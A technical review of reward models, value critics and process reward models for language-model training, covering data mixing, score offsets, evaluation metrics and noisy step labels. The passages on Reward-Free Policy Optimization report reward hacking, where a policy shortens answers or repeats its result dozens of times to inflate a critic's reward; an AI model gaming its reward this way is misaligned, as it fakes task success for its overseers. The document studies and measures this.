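Whether mixing data sources helps can depend on how much weight each pair gets. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, trained reward models on 45,000 human comparisons from the Arena platform, on 110,000 comparisons labelled by Gemini 3 Flash, and on both. Simply combining the two sets was no better than using the human data alone. They then used a small trusted dataset from the target domain to learn a weight for every pair. Their method calculates how the loss on the trusted data would change if a training pair counted slightly more, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats. With learned weights, the mix did better than either source alone.

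Either data quality or relevance could explain this. In another experiment, Driss and colleagues trained on about 155,000 Arena comparisons and tested on science, mathematics and code. Without weights, the loss was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 of a model that gives every answer a 50% chance. With weights, it fell to 0.557. This could happen even if the Arena labels were correct, because many of the pairs concern other subjects. But the trusted labels came from qualified annotators and automatic checks, so the weights may also have favoured carefully judged pairs.

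Comparisons between datasets also suggest that relevance matters. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a reward model trained on 100,000 Arena comparisons scored 69.4% on a benchmark of human preferences and 52.2% on RewardBench 2. A second model, trained on a preference mix made for the language model Olmo 2, scored 63.1% and 66.7% on the same two benchmarks. The second model had the higher average over seven benchmarks, 69.4% against 61.7%, even though it was worse at predicting human preferences.

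For some tasks, the base model matters more than the preference data. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, a reward model based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6% on mathematics, compared with 69.9% for one based on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) improved a general reward model without new preference pairs by averaging its weights with those of a language model trained on mathematics. Its accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics problems rose from 68.2% to 85.2%, but fell by 2.9 points on difficult chat prompts and 0.8 on safety. When picking the best of 16 answers to school mathematics problems, the merged model chose a correct one 40.5% of the time, up from 35.3% for the original. The original model apparently lacked mathematical knowledge rather than preference examples.

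The most plausible explanation is that pooling hurts when the tasks conflict and the model is too weak to tell them apart, and helps when each source covers something the others lack. Quan trained a small model on only a few thousand examples per task. Malik and colleagues used stronger base models and far more data, and their two sources had complementary strengths. Training a larger base model on Quan's data would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

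### Reward offsets

The average reward that a team reports can change even when the ranking of the answers to each prompt stays the same, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, not on their overall level. Suppose a reward model adds 2 to every score on coding prompts, and that the average reward would otherwise be 1 on both coding and other prompts. The average is then 2 on a test set that is half coding and 2.5 on one that is three quarters coding.

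A filter that removes more advice requests than coding tasks could raise the share of coding tasks in a prompt set from one half to three quarters. The average reward would then rise from 2 to 2.5, even with the same reward model and policy. Retraining the reward model could also change the offsets.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Helping or Herding?* when combining several reward models. Suppose model A scores two answers 3.0 and 2.0, while model B scores them 0.5 and 1.0. A cautious rule that takes the lower score for each answer uses B's score both times and picks the second answer, even though A prefers the first by a wider margin than B prefers the second. Shifting each model's scores to average zero gives 0.5 and −0.5 for A, and −0.25 and 0.25 for B. The lower scores are then −0.25 and −0.5, so the same rule picks the first answer.

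To avoid this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. The penalty pulls each pair's average score towards zero without preventing the two scores from moving apart. This makes different reward models easier to combine, but it doesn't ensure that equal scores on different prompts reflect equal quality. If the policy answers coding prompts very well and requests for advice badly, the scores from a reward model whose pairs all average zero may not reflect that difference.

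*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) suggests having annotators compare answers to different prompts, which would give the loss information about the offsets. The paper proposes this to improve label quality. If average scores differ between prompts, two answers to different prompts will usually be further apart in score than two answers to the same prompt, so annotators should find the better one more easily. This assumes that people can judge whether a good poem is better than a mediocre program, and annotators might disagree about that more than about two poems.

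### Changes in prompt shares

Offsets don't affect pairwise accuracy, but the mix of prompts does. If a share s_d of the test pairs comes from domain d and the reward model has an accuracy of a_d there, its overall accuracy is

$$A = \sum_d s_d\,a_d.$$

A reward model that gets 90% of coding pairs and 60% of advice pairs right has an accuracy of 75% on an equal mix of the two, and 84% on a test set that is 80% coding and 20% advice. If the share of coding pairs increases between tests, average accuracy can rise even when the model gets worse at both. A new model that gets 88% of coding pairs and 58% of advice pairs right would score 82% on the second test set, 7 percentage points more than the old model scored on the first.

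Filtering can easily change the mix of sources enough to affect measured accuracy. The filtering for R3 raised the share of the main code and mathematics sources from 30% to 47%. If a test set changed in the same way, a model with 90% accuracy on those sources and 60% on the rest would gain 5.1 points in overall accuracy.

Even on a fixed test set, the overall score depends on how the domains are weighted. RewardBench 2 gives its six domains equal weight, although they range from 102 to 495 prompts. With equal weights, Malik and colleagues' Qwen-based reward model, trained on both sources, beats the Llama-based one by 73.3 to 72.8. Weighting by the number of prompts puts the Llama-based model ahead by 78.7 to 75.5. The Qwen-based model did very well on ties, the smallest domain, and worse on safety and focus, two of the largest. Neither weighting is wrong, but a developer of a customer service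 assistant would need different weights from a developer of a mathematics tutor.

### Which comparisons are valid

The average rewards of two policies are comparable when one reward model scores both on the same prompts, because subtracting the averages cancels each prompt's offset. The difference still depends on each domain's share of the prompts and the size of the score gap in that domain, so a large gain on coding can outweigh a loss on advice.

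Each prompt's scores have their own offset, which doesn't cancel when scores are compared across prompts. Subtracting the score of a fixed reference answer to each prompt removes these offsets and makes results on different prompt sets easier to interpret. Two reward models may still be on different scales after this subtraction, because one may spread its scores more widely than the other.

Even when rewards can be validly compared, the policy with the higher reward may not give better answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) found that policies trained on mixed data earned lower rewards during training in every domain than policies trained on that domain alone, but did about as well or better on separate tests. The paper suggests that mixing may have reduced reward hacking.

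Teams should also publish pairwise accuracy, and the number of test pairs, for each domain. Readers can then work out the average for their own mix of prompts and see whether a gain comes from the domains they care about. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can tell which of several differently styled answers suits a request. A reward model built from Tulu 3 averaged 62.7%, and a scoring method using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 61.3%. On safety prompts, however, the Qwen method scored higher, at 68.9% compared with 63.9% for the Tulu model.

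## Value models on mixed prompts: recognising easy questions and ranking answers

On a mixed prompt set, a value model can score well on the usual measures without distinguishing between good and bad answers to the same prompt. Those measures, explained variance and AUC over the whole set, both rise when the model predicts which prompts are easy for the policy. Scoring one prompt's answers higher than another's doesn't affect a reward model's pairwise accuracy.

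### A critic that recognises only the prompt

Suppose a test set has two equally frequent prompts. The policy answers the first correctly 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. A critic outputs 0.9 for every answer to the first prompt and 0.1 for every answer to the second.

Half of all the answers are correct, so the rewards have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Within each prompt, the critic's errors have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The explained variance is therefore

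$$1 - \frac{0.09}{0.25} = 0.64.$$

The overall AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. The correct answer comes from the easy prompt with probability 0.9, and the wrong one comes from the hard prompt with probability 0.9, so the correct answer scores higher in 81% of draws. In another 18%, both answers come from the same prompt and tie. The overall AUC is therefore 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90. Within either prompt every pair ties, so the within-prompt AUC is 0.5, the same as for random scores.

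The explained variance of such a critic equals the variance of the success rates between prompts, divided by the total variance of the rewards. It depends entirely on the mix of prompts:

| Success rates of equally frequent prompts | Explained variance | Overall AUC | Within-prompt AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

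If a team treats mixed outcomes on one prompt as a sign of noisy labels and drops such prompts, explained variance rises from 0.43 (second row) to 0.64 (first row), even though the critic is unchanged.

Recognising easy prompts helps training somewhat. PPO subtracts the critic's prediction from the reward, which makes the updates less noisy. In the first example, subtracting a constant 0.5 would leave a variance of 0.25, while subtracting the critic's predictions leaves 0.09. But GRPO gets nearly the same benefit without a critic. The critic also gives every token in an answer the same credit, so it can't help identify the step where a solution went wrong. It is useless for best-of-N because it gives all N answers the same score.

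### Ranking whole attempts at one problem

Li and colleagues measured both abilities in one critic. They trained it during a PPO run on competition mathematics, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, with 563,200 answers labelled by a verifier. They then took eight attempts at each of 128 problems, cut them off at different lengths, and had the critic predict from each fragment whether the full attempt would be correct.

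| Tokens seen | Overall AUC | Within-problem AUC | Share of score variance between problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.958 | 0.526 | 99.6% |
| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.600 | 98.2% |
| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.647 | 95.5% |
| 3,072 | 0.969 | 0.735 | 92.4% |
| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.836 | 90.5% |
| 5,120 | 0.979 | 0.843 | 90.4% |

After 256 tokens, the critic closely resembled the one in the two-prompt example. Its overall AUC was already excellent, but nearly all the variation in its scores came from differences between problems, and it ranked attempts at the same problem little better than chance. By 4,096 tokens it ranked them well, though overall AUC had risen by less than 0.02. Only 46 of the 128 problems had both correct and wrong attempts, so the other 82 counted only towards overall AUC.

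Part of the later improvement could come from fragments that already contain a final answer. But among attempts that had not yet produced one, within-problem AUC was still between 0.84 and 0.92 from 4,096 tokens on, although the number of usable problems fell from 30 to 12.

Unfinished attempts also make the ranking easier. The policy had to stop at 5,120 tokens, and attempts that hit this cap were correct only 8% to 14% of the time, so an unfinished attempt is usually easy to rank low. In a larger test with 32 attempts at each of 512 problems, the critic had a within-problem AUC of 0.84 over all attempts and 0.75 over finished ones. Preferring the shorter attempt gave 0.58. The critic can clearly rank attempts at the same problem, but much less well than one would expect from its overall AUC of 0.96 in the same test.

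### Explained variance within one training run

Explained variance can still be a useful guide if the prompts stay the same. Li and colleagues compared nine checkpoints from one run, using each to score the same sets of answers. The explained variance in the training log correlated at 0.91 with within-problem AUC, and the correlation rose to 0.98 when they recalculated explained variance on the fixed answers. A team can therefore use the logged figure to see whether a critic is still improving, without sampling dozens of answers to each problem.

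The correlation comes from a single run in which most measures improved together, so it doesn't show that explained variance can compare critics tested on different prompts. Overall AUC rose from 0.913 to 0.965 while within-problem AUC rose from 0.765 to 0.842, so overall AUC would have looked like a good guide too. Explained variance and within-problem AUC also sometimes changed by different amounts. Between the fifth and sixth checkpoints, explained variance fell from 0.59 to 0.54, while within-problem AUC barely changed. Explained variance depends on the scale of the predictions as well as their order, so it can fall even when a critic ranks answers as well as before.

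A change in the answers can matter as much as a change in the prompts. Li and colleagues tested whether the critic would work if the policy had to stop after 1,024 tokens. When they cut existing long answers to that length, explained variance was 0.55, and 88% of the answers the critic rated as correct were correct. When the policy generated answers under the cap, these figures were −0.49 and 21%. Less than 1% of these answers finished, and the critic had not been trained on such answers. Testing only on the shortened answers would have wrongly suggested that the critic worked under the cap.

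### Using the value as the reward

Li and colleagues then froze the critic and replaced the verifier's reward with the critic's value at the last token. They call the method Reward-Free Policy Optimization, although the critic had learned from the verifier's labels.

The critic's values had a length bias. Longer answers were more often wrong, so they should score lower on average. Accuracy fell from 92% for the shortest tenth of answers to 14% for those that hit the cap, and the mean value fell from 0.88 to 0.13. But values also fell with length among answers with the same outcome. The mean value of correct answers that finished before the cap fell from 0.92 to 0.61 as length increased. The correlation between value and length was −0.43 for attempts at the same problem with the same outcome. A policy could therefore raise its reward by writing shorter answers.

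An early run with the raw value as the reward showed clear reward hacking. Answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The average value exceeded the true share of correct answers by 0.19 at the start and by 0.70 at step 100. Accuracy on held-out problems had fallen by 17 points by step 100 and by 32 points by step 230.

To remove the bias, the team estimated how the value changes with length among answers with the same outcome. They sorted 512 labelled answers into ten groups by length and measured how far the correct answers in each group scored from the average correct answer, and how far the wrong ones scored from the average wrong answer. The mean of the two differences is the length correction b. If the correct answers in the longest group score 0.20 below average and the wrong ones 0.10 below, b is −0.15, and subtracting it raises every answer in that group by 0.15. The final reward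 also has a threshold τ:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v(x,y) - b(\ell(y)) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where v is the critic's value and ℓ is the length of the answer. With τ at 0.52, this rule agreed with the verifier on 93.4% of the 512 answers.

The length correction did not work for long without the threshold. Four runs used the continuous value and differed in the strength of the correction, measured by how much it varied between answers to one problem relative to the gap between correct and wrong answers. These are their accuracies on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition:

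| Strength of length correction | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.8% | 17.1% | −35% |
| 16% | 24.2% | 22.1% | −4% |
| 34% | 25.4% | 19.6% | +13% |
| 56% | 29.2% | 16.2% | +34% |

The starting policy scored 21.2%, and PPO with the verifier peaked at 25.0%. The run with the strongest correction exceeded that peak for a while, so the continuous value apparently contains useful information that the threshold discards. AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, and a peak is the best of many noisy measurements, but the lead over the runs with a threshold remained after adjusting for this (25.7% against at most 22.7%). The gain did not last, and by step 250 the average answer stated its result 68 times, up from fewer than 2 at the start, and nearly all answers reached the token cap.

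With the threshold, an answer that already counts as correct gets no extra reward for a higher score. In three runs of more than 300 steps, average answer length stayed within 13% of its starting value. The length correction was still necessary, because in a run with only the threshold, answers became 20% shorter within 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points.

A verifier checked the resulting policies' answers to three sets of competition problems and GPQA. One of the policies trained with the critic's reward averaged 41.1%, compared with 41.8% for PPO with the verifier and 40.0% for the starting policy. The critic's reward worked nearly as well as real labels, but real labels added only 1.8 points. The starting policy had already been trained with PPO for 700 steps, which may have left little to gain.

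Even with the threshold, the reward became less accurate during training. Over 300 steps, the share of answers it counted as correct rose by about five or six percentage points, while the share that were correct rose by one or two. The critic ranked answers as well as before, but more wrong answers passed the fixed threshold as the policy changed.

### Ranking possible next steps

PPO uses the critic to credit individual steps, so ranking whole attempts well is not enough. The critic's estimates must also reflect whether one step makes success more likely than another would have. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025; first released in 2024) tested this in *VinePPO* on critics from PPO runs on school and competition mathematics. They estimated the true value of a partial solution by having the policy finish it 256 times and counting the correct results.

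The critics looked well trained by the usual measure, with explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9. These figures are not comparable with Li and colleagues' because these compare predictions with estimated true values, so chance variation in single outcomes doesn't lower them.

The researchers then sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of the training run, the critic of their 7-billion-parameter model did little better than guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. Its errors also grew towards the end of solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic can rely on memory for early steps, which resemble the training data, but that later steps are more varied.

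Choosing the best of five steps is a hard test because most steps don't change the chance of success, so the candidates are often nearly tied. Even 256 samples leave a standard error of up to 0.03. But averaging over a few sampled continuations identified the best step much more often than the critic did, so the differences were large enough to detect.

The result is compatible with the good ranking that Li and colleagues found. Two long attempts at a problem can differ in thousands of tokens, and one may contain an obvious mistake, whereas two candidate next steps share everything before them. Li and colleagues' critic was also near chance over the first 512 tokens, and answers in the VinePPO experiments were limited to 1,024 tokens.

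VinePPO replaces PPO's critic with the average result of nine continuations from each step. Its final answers were more accurate than PPO's with both models and on both datasets. On competition mathematics it matched PPO's best result with 2.8 times fewer updates for the larger model and 9 times fewer for the smaller one. Each update took up to five times as long, but the total time was still shorter. Accuracy also rose as the number of continuations went from one to three to nine. Since only the value estimates differed, this is strong evidence that better estimates within a prompt lead to better answers, at least in mathematics.

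### A critic that sees other attempts

Sampling continuations from every step takes a lot of compute, and two projects from 2026 try to make better use of a trained critic instead. *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic more information. Its method, πPPO, samples eight answers to each prompt. When the critic evaluates one answer, its input also includes two of the others, normally one correct and one wrong, each labelled as such. If the other seven are all correct or all wrong, both have that label, and if all seven are wrong, the input also includes the reference answer.

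The policy never receives this extra material, so it works as usual after training. The critic's prediction is still a valid baseline for PPO because the extra material doesn't depend on which token the policy picks next. Subtracting the prediction therefore changes the noise in an update but not its expected direction.

The table shows explained variance and the average accuracy on five mathematics competitions:

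| Policy | Method and critic size | Explained variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | PPO, 4 billion | 0.446 | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | πPPO, 4 billion | 0.692 | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | πPPO, 0.6 billion | 0.655 | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | PPO, 8 billion | 0.564 | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | πPPO, 8 billion | 0.659 | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | πPPO, 1.7 billion | 0.632 | 49.9% |

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, was the best method without a critic, reaching 46.2% and 49.3%. πPPO scored higher even with small critics, and with full-sized critics it led on all five competitions for both policies.

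The explained variance could be higher because two correct attempts by the same policy suggest that the prompt is easy, so the labels alone help the critic predict the outcome. Liang and colleagues also report that near the end of an answer, their critic gave a successful attempt a higher value than a failed one 94% of the time, compared with 78% for PPO's critic. Their measure doesn't require the two attempts to share a prompt, so recognising easy prompts can also raise this score.

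A second test compared only attempts at the same prompt, so recognising easy prompts couldn't help a critic score higher. The critics had to pick the partial solution with the highest true value, estimated from 256 continuations. On a scale where guessing gets 0% and perfect choices get 100%, πPPO's critic reached about 50% near the end of the answers and PPO's about 15%.

Most of the gain apparently depends on giving the critic both a correct and a wrong attempt, labelled as such. Checking the final result could explain part of the gain, since the critic can compare the end of an answer with a correct attempt. But giving the critic only the reference answer produced accuracies of 45.6% and 48.5%, far below full πPPO. Giving it two attempts with the same outcome, or omitting the labels, also lost most of the gain.

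It was still weak on individual steps. For the two kinds of step that made up about 90% of the reasoning, changes in its predictions correlated at roughly 0.2 with changes in the true value. The correlation for PPO's critic was close to zero.

### Using the critic only when it helps

In *EVPO*, Pan and colleagues keep an ordinary critic but ignore it when its explained variance is zero or less. Suppose the critic's prediction equals the true value plus an error with variance P_A. Let P_B be the variance of the true values, and N the variance that comes from luck in how an answer turns out. The prediction misses the reward by a variance of N + P_A, and the reward itself has a variance of N + P_B, so

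$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{N + P_A}{N + P_B} = \frac{P_B - P_A}{P_B + N}.$$

Explained variance is positive exactly when the critic's error is smaller than the error of predicting the average reward for every answer, which equals the spread of the true values. When explained variance is positive, EVPO subtracts the critic's prediction, as PPO does. Otherwise it subtracts the average reward, as GRPO does.

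The published EVPO algorithm avoids the problem with mixed prompts by calculating explained variance separately for each prompt, from several answers to it. The critic in the two-prompt example has an explained variance of 0.64 over the whole set but exactly 0 within each prompt, so EVPO would use the average instead of the critic. If a team calculated one figure for the whole batch, EVPO would use the critic.

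To test whether a bad critic harms the policy, Pan and colleagues added random noise to the predictions of a trained critic. Success on FrozenLake, a grid game with slippery ice, fell steadily as the noise increased. They also compared EVPO with PPO and GRPO on four tasks, including WebShop, a simulated online shop. These are the best success rates that each method reached:

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
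|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| WebShop | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

The gain on Sokoban is large, but the lead of almost four points on mathematics is weaker evidence, because the test had only 32 problems and the team reports each method's best result on those same problems.

Pan and colleagues prove that EVPO's updates are never noisier than those of the better fixed method. The proof assumes the true explained variance is known, but EVPO has to estimate it from a few answers. In their experiments, a cut-off of zero worked better than cut-offs 0.1 or 0.2 above or below it, so the estimate seems good enough to be useful.

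Li and colleagues attribute PPO's reputation for instability to the way it updates the policy rather than to the critic. When they made several updates from each batch of answers, 23 of 29 runs failed, compared with 8 of 45 with one update per batch. The runs also differed in their rewards and starting policies, so the number of updates may not explain the whole difference. These results also concern only training stability, and a stable run can still have a critic that ranks steps badly.

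### How much data a value model needs

Tree search is a direct test of ranking within a prompt, because the search compares only continuations of the same problem. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, used a value model to decide which partial solutions Llama 2 7B should continue. They trained it on three sets of answers:

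- The "pure" set came from the last checkpoint of the policy's initial training on example solutions.
- The "pure, less" set was a third of the pure set.
- The "mixed" set came from checkpoints throughout that training. "Mixed" here refers to answers from several versions of the policy, and not to prompts from several tasks.

The table shows the share of problems solved with two search methods. The last column instead shows the share solved by a vote among ten complete answers, weighted by a reward model trained on the same data.

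| Training data | Breadth-first search | Monte Carlo tree search | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure, less | 50.0% ± 0.3 | 49.7% ± 1.1 | 55.5% ± 0.6 |
| Pure | 52.7% ± 0.8 | 52.7% ± 0.8 | 55.3% ± 0.5 |
| Mixed | 52.5% ± 1.3 | 51.9% ± 0.6 | 55.9% ± 0.7 |

Cutting the data to a third lowered the value model's result by about three points but made no difference to the vote. Feng and colleagues conclude that value models need as much data as possible and that reward models benefit from diverse data. The results support the first conclusion better than the second, since the mixed set's lead of 0.6 points in the vote is about as large as the margins of error. A filter that removes most of a value model's data therefore has to make up for a real loss, and comparing it with a random subset of the same size would hide that loss.

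The value model guided search better than GPT-3.5, a much stronger language model that judged partial solutions from a prompt alone. With the same policy, search solved 64.8% of problems in the arithmetic puzzle Game24 when guided by the value model and 21.0% when guided by GPT-3.5. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 52.5% and 45.8%. A weighted vote over complete answers did as well on GSM8K (52.3%) as search guided by the value model when both generated about 500 tokens per problem. Ranking partial solutions instead of finished ones gave no advantage on GSM8K, but it raised the Game24 score by about 14 points.

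### Value models trained on preferences

Open-ended requests have no verifier, so PPO normally needs two learned models: a reward model trained on preference data and a critic that learns to predict the reward model's scores. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), which trains a value model directly on the preference data, freezes it and uses it as the only feedback for the policy. Because the right value depends on the policy, the value model also receives examples of how the policy answers unrelated prompts.

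The experiments used two kinds of training target. One was the score that UltraFeedback gives to each answer, and the other was +1 for the winner of a preference pair and −1 for the loser. The results were similar, although on mixed prompts the value model can reduce its error on the scores by recognising prompts that most language models answer well. With one winner and one loser per pair, the average target for every prompt is 0, so recognising the prompt doesn't help and the model has to tell the answers apart.

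Huang and colleagues argue that training a reward model and then a critic adds no information beyond the preference data, so training the value model directly loses nothing. Their proof shows that the policy updates are nearly the same if both routes produce accurate values, but it doesn't show that the direct route does. A reward model can score the policy's new answers during PPO, so the critic can learn from them. A frozen value model has to generalise to those answers from training answers written by other language models.

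They tested the trained policies on the chat benchmarks MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. They report that DVPO matched or beat established methods, including PPO and GRPO, while using 30–40% less GPU memory and 30–45% less training time. The competing methods learned from a reward model trained on the same data, so the comparison between methods is reasonably fair. However, GPT-4 models normally grade answers on these benchmarks, and GPT-4 also produced UltraFeedback's scores, so the grading is not fully independent of those scores. Shared preferences would affect all the methods alike, but they could exaggerate how much any method improved on the starting policy.

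## Filtering step labels in process reward models

Process reward models need a label for every step of a solution. Because expert labeling is slow and expensive, many projects instead derive the labels automatically from final answers. The automatic labels contain so many errors that filtering them makes a large difference, but the most common test of a process reward model barely shows it.

### Monte Carlo labels

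Monte Carlo estimation labels a solution step by checking whether continuations from it reach the known answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team had a language model write eight continuations from each step. A hard label marks the step correct if at least one of the eight reaches the known answer, while a soft label is the share that reach it.

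Suppose a solution contains the step "12 × 15 = 170". Most continuations will use the wrong value, but some will correct it to 180 and reach the right answer. If one in ten does, there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) that at least one of eight continuations succeeds and the wrong step gets the label "correct". Hard problems produce the opposite error. If the language model reaches the right answer from a correct step only 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight continuations fail and the correct step gets the label "wrong".

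Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, give the general formula. If a single continuation succeeds with probability r, the probability of a "correct" label from N continuations is

$$1 - (1 - r)^N.$$

Sampling 16 continuations instead of eight doesn't solve the problem, because the wrong multiplication still gets the label "correct" 81% of the time. Requiring more than one success would catch more wrong steps but would also reject more correct steps on hard problems. When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold, their process reward models got worse.

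Because r is the value of the partial solution, it can be 0.9 after a mistake in an easy problem and 0.05 after correct work on a hard one. No threshold on r therefore separates correct steps from wrong ones. It also depends on which language model writes the continuations, while the correctness of a step does not. *GPRM* (2026) judges separately whether a step is correct and whether it still helps solve the problem.

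*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu et al., 2026) compared hard labels with human labels from PRM800K, a public dataset of step judgements. The two matched on only 61% to 67% of steps. Larger language models didn't produce better labels. Agreement was 63% with continuations from a general model with 32 billion parameters and 66% with those from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. One likely reason is that a stronger model more often recovers from a mistaken step, which is then labelled correct.

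### Consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues filtered their Monte Carlo labels with an LLM judge. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to find the first wrong step, if any, in each solution, and kept a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the error was. About 40% of 860,000 solutions passed.

The team tested the resulting process reward models with best-of-8 on seven test sets, where only the final answer counted, and on ProcessBench. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes ProcessBench as solutions by various language models to problems from four mathematics datasets of increasing difficulty. Each solution is labeled with the position of its first wrong step, or as having no wrong step.

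The ProcessBench score, called F1, combines two accuracies. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the exact first error, and b the share of sound solutions that it accepts. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A model that accepts every solution finds none of the errors and scores 0%. A model that finds 12.7% of the errors and accepts 41.3% of the sound solutions scores 19.4%.

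On ProcessBench, the process reward model trained on the filtered solutions did much better than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for all 860,000 solutions. The three models scored nearly the same in best-of-8.

Removing bad data explains at most part of the improvement on ProcessBench. Every label that passes the filter is also the judge's label, so the new model may simply have learned to locate errors as the judge does. If so, the filter's benefit is that training needed only 40% of the solutions. But a random 40% of the judge's labels might have worked nearly as well, and the comparison doesn't include such a sample.

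In a larger experiment with 3 million unfiltered solutions, hard and soft labels gave similar results. After consensus filtering cut the set to 1.5 million, hard labels were clearly better on both tests. Zhang and colleagues think that noise had hidden the difference.

### The reversed rankings

The Qwen team also compared three sources of step labels without filtering. The Monte Carlo and judge labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, and the human labels came from PRM800K, which supplied about 264,000 training samples.

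| Source of labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1, average | F1 on school problems (GSM8K) | F1 on the hardest set (Omni-MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 65.9% | 40.1% | 74.0% | 19.8% |
| LLM judge | 65.3% | 46.5% | 60.9% | 36.1% |
| Human | 64.9% | 56.5% | 68.2% | 44.3% |

The ranking by best-of-8 is the reverse of the ranking by average F1. The F1 differences are large, especially on hard problems, where Monte Carlo labels should be least reliable. The best-of-8 differences are small, and more than two thirds of the one-point gap between Monte Carlo and human labels comes from one test set, Minerva Math, which has only 272 problems. It is safer to conclude that the best-of-8 scores do not separate the three models than that Monte Carlo labels are better for selecting answers. None of the three models beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%.

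Some test sets left little room for improvement. On GSM8K, majority voting was right 96.7% of the time, and a perfect selector would have reached 98.1%. All three models scored 96.9% or 97.0%.

Best-of-8 also gives no credit for detecting a flawed step in a solution with the right answer. When people checked a sample of the policy's correct answers, a substantial share rested on wrong steps, and the share grew with the difficulty of the problem. If two mistakes cancel out in one solution and the other seven solutions end in wrong answers, a process reward model that detects the mistakes may pick one of the seven and lose the point. A model trained on Monte Carlo labels is less likely to mark that solution down, because continuations from the same kind of mistake often reached the right answer in training.

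ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step. A process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd, a public set of Monte Carlo labels, found the error in 3.8% of them, averaged over the four difficulty levels. A model trained on human labels found it in 38.2%, and the Qwen team's final model, trained on 1.5 million filtered solutions, found it in 53.9%.

Monte Carlo labels also suit best-of-8 because their values predict the final result, which is all best-of-8 measures. At the last step, the value is close to a label for whether the answer is correct. In several public process reward models, the lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40% of solutions, so their choices depended heavily on the final answer.

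The method of combining step scores also affects which answers are selected. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the scores in their main comparison, which makes sense for probabilities that separate steps are correct but less sense for values. If the values after three steps are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the solution now has a 90% chance of success, but the product is 0.43. Models trained on Monte Carlo labels selected answers better with only the last score, while the other models did better with the product or the minimum. The main comparison therefore probably understates how well the Monte Carlo model can select answers.

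A common metric can thus fail to show a real improvement, as well as show a false one. A team that tracked only best-of-8 would have concluded that consensus filtering discarded 60% of the data without improving the model. Best-of-8 isn't completely insensitive, since the final Qwen model scored 67.6%, compared with 65.5% for an earlier model trained on unfiltered Monte Carlo labels. But ProcessBench F1 rose much more between the same two models, from 40.2% to 73.5%.

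### Cases where both scores rose

Two later projects cleaned Monte Carlo labels without changing the number of training solutions, and both measures improved. Xie and colleagues used an LLM judge to read the continuations instead of the original steps. If a continuation reached the right answer by explicitly correcting the step being labeled, they counted it as a failure. In the multiplication example, a continuation that changes 170 to 180 would no longer make the step look correct.

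They then trained a process reward model on the new labels. Where its scores differed strongly from the labels, they replaced the labels with the scores and retrained the model, repeating this several times. This is circular, since a confident mistake by the model becomes a training label. But people labelled the errors in ProcessBench, so the higher F1 is good evidence that the replacements helped overall.

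Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, found that Monte Carlo labels tend to place the first error too early when the language model rarely solves the problem. When the model usually solves it, the labels often place the error slightly too late, because the model can still recover from its first mistake. SCAN therefore leaves out problems with low success rates. For the last two steps before the apparent error, it also replaces the label of 1 with the share of successful continuations divided by the model's success rate on the whole problem, capped at 1. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time but only two of eight continuations from a step succeed, that step's label becomes 0.25/0.8, or about 0.31.

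| Project and training labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues: Monte Carlo | 128,000 | 71.5% | 30.4% |
| Xie and colleagues: self-corrections removed | 128,000 | 74.7% | 44.3% |
| Xie and colleagues: plus repeated relabelling | 128,000 | 75.9% | 57.4% |
| Ding and colleagues: Monte Carlo and a judge | 100,000 | 69.0% | 52.5% |
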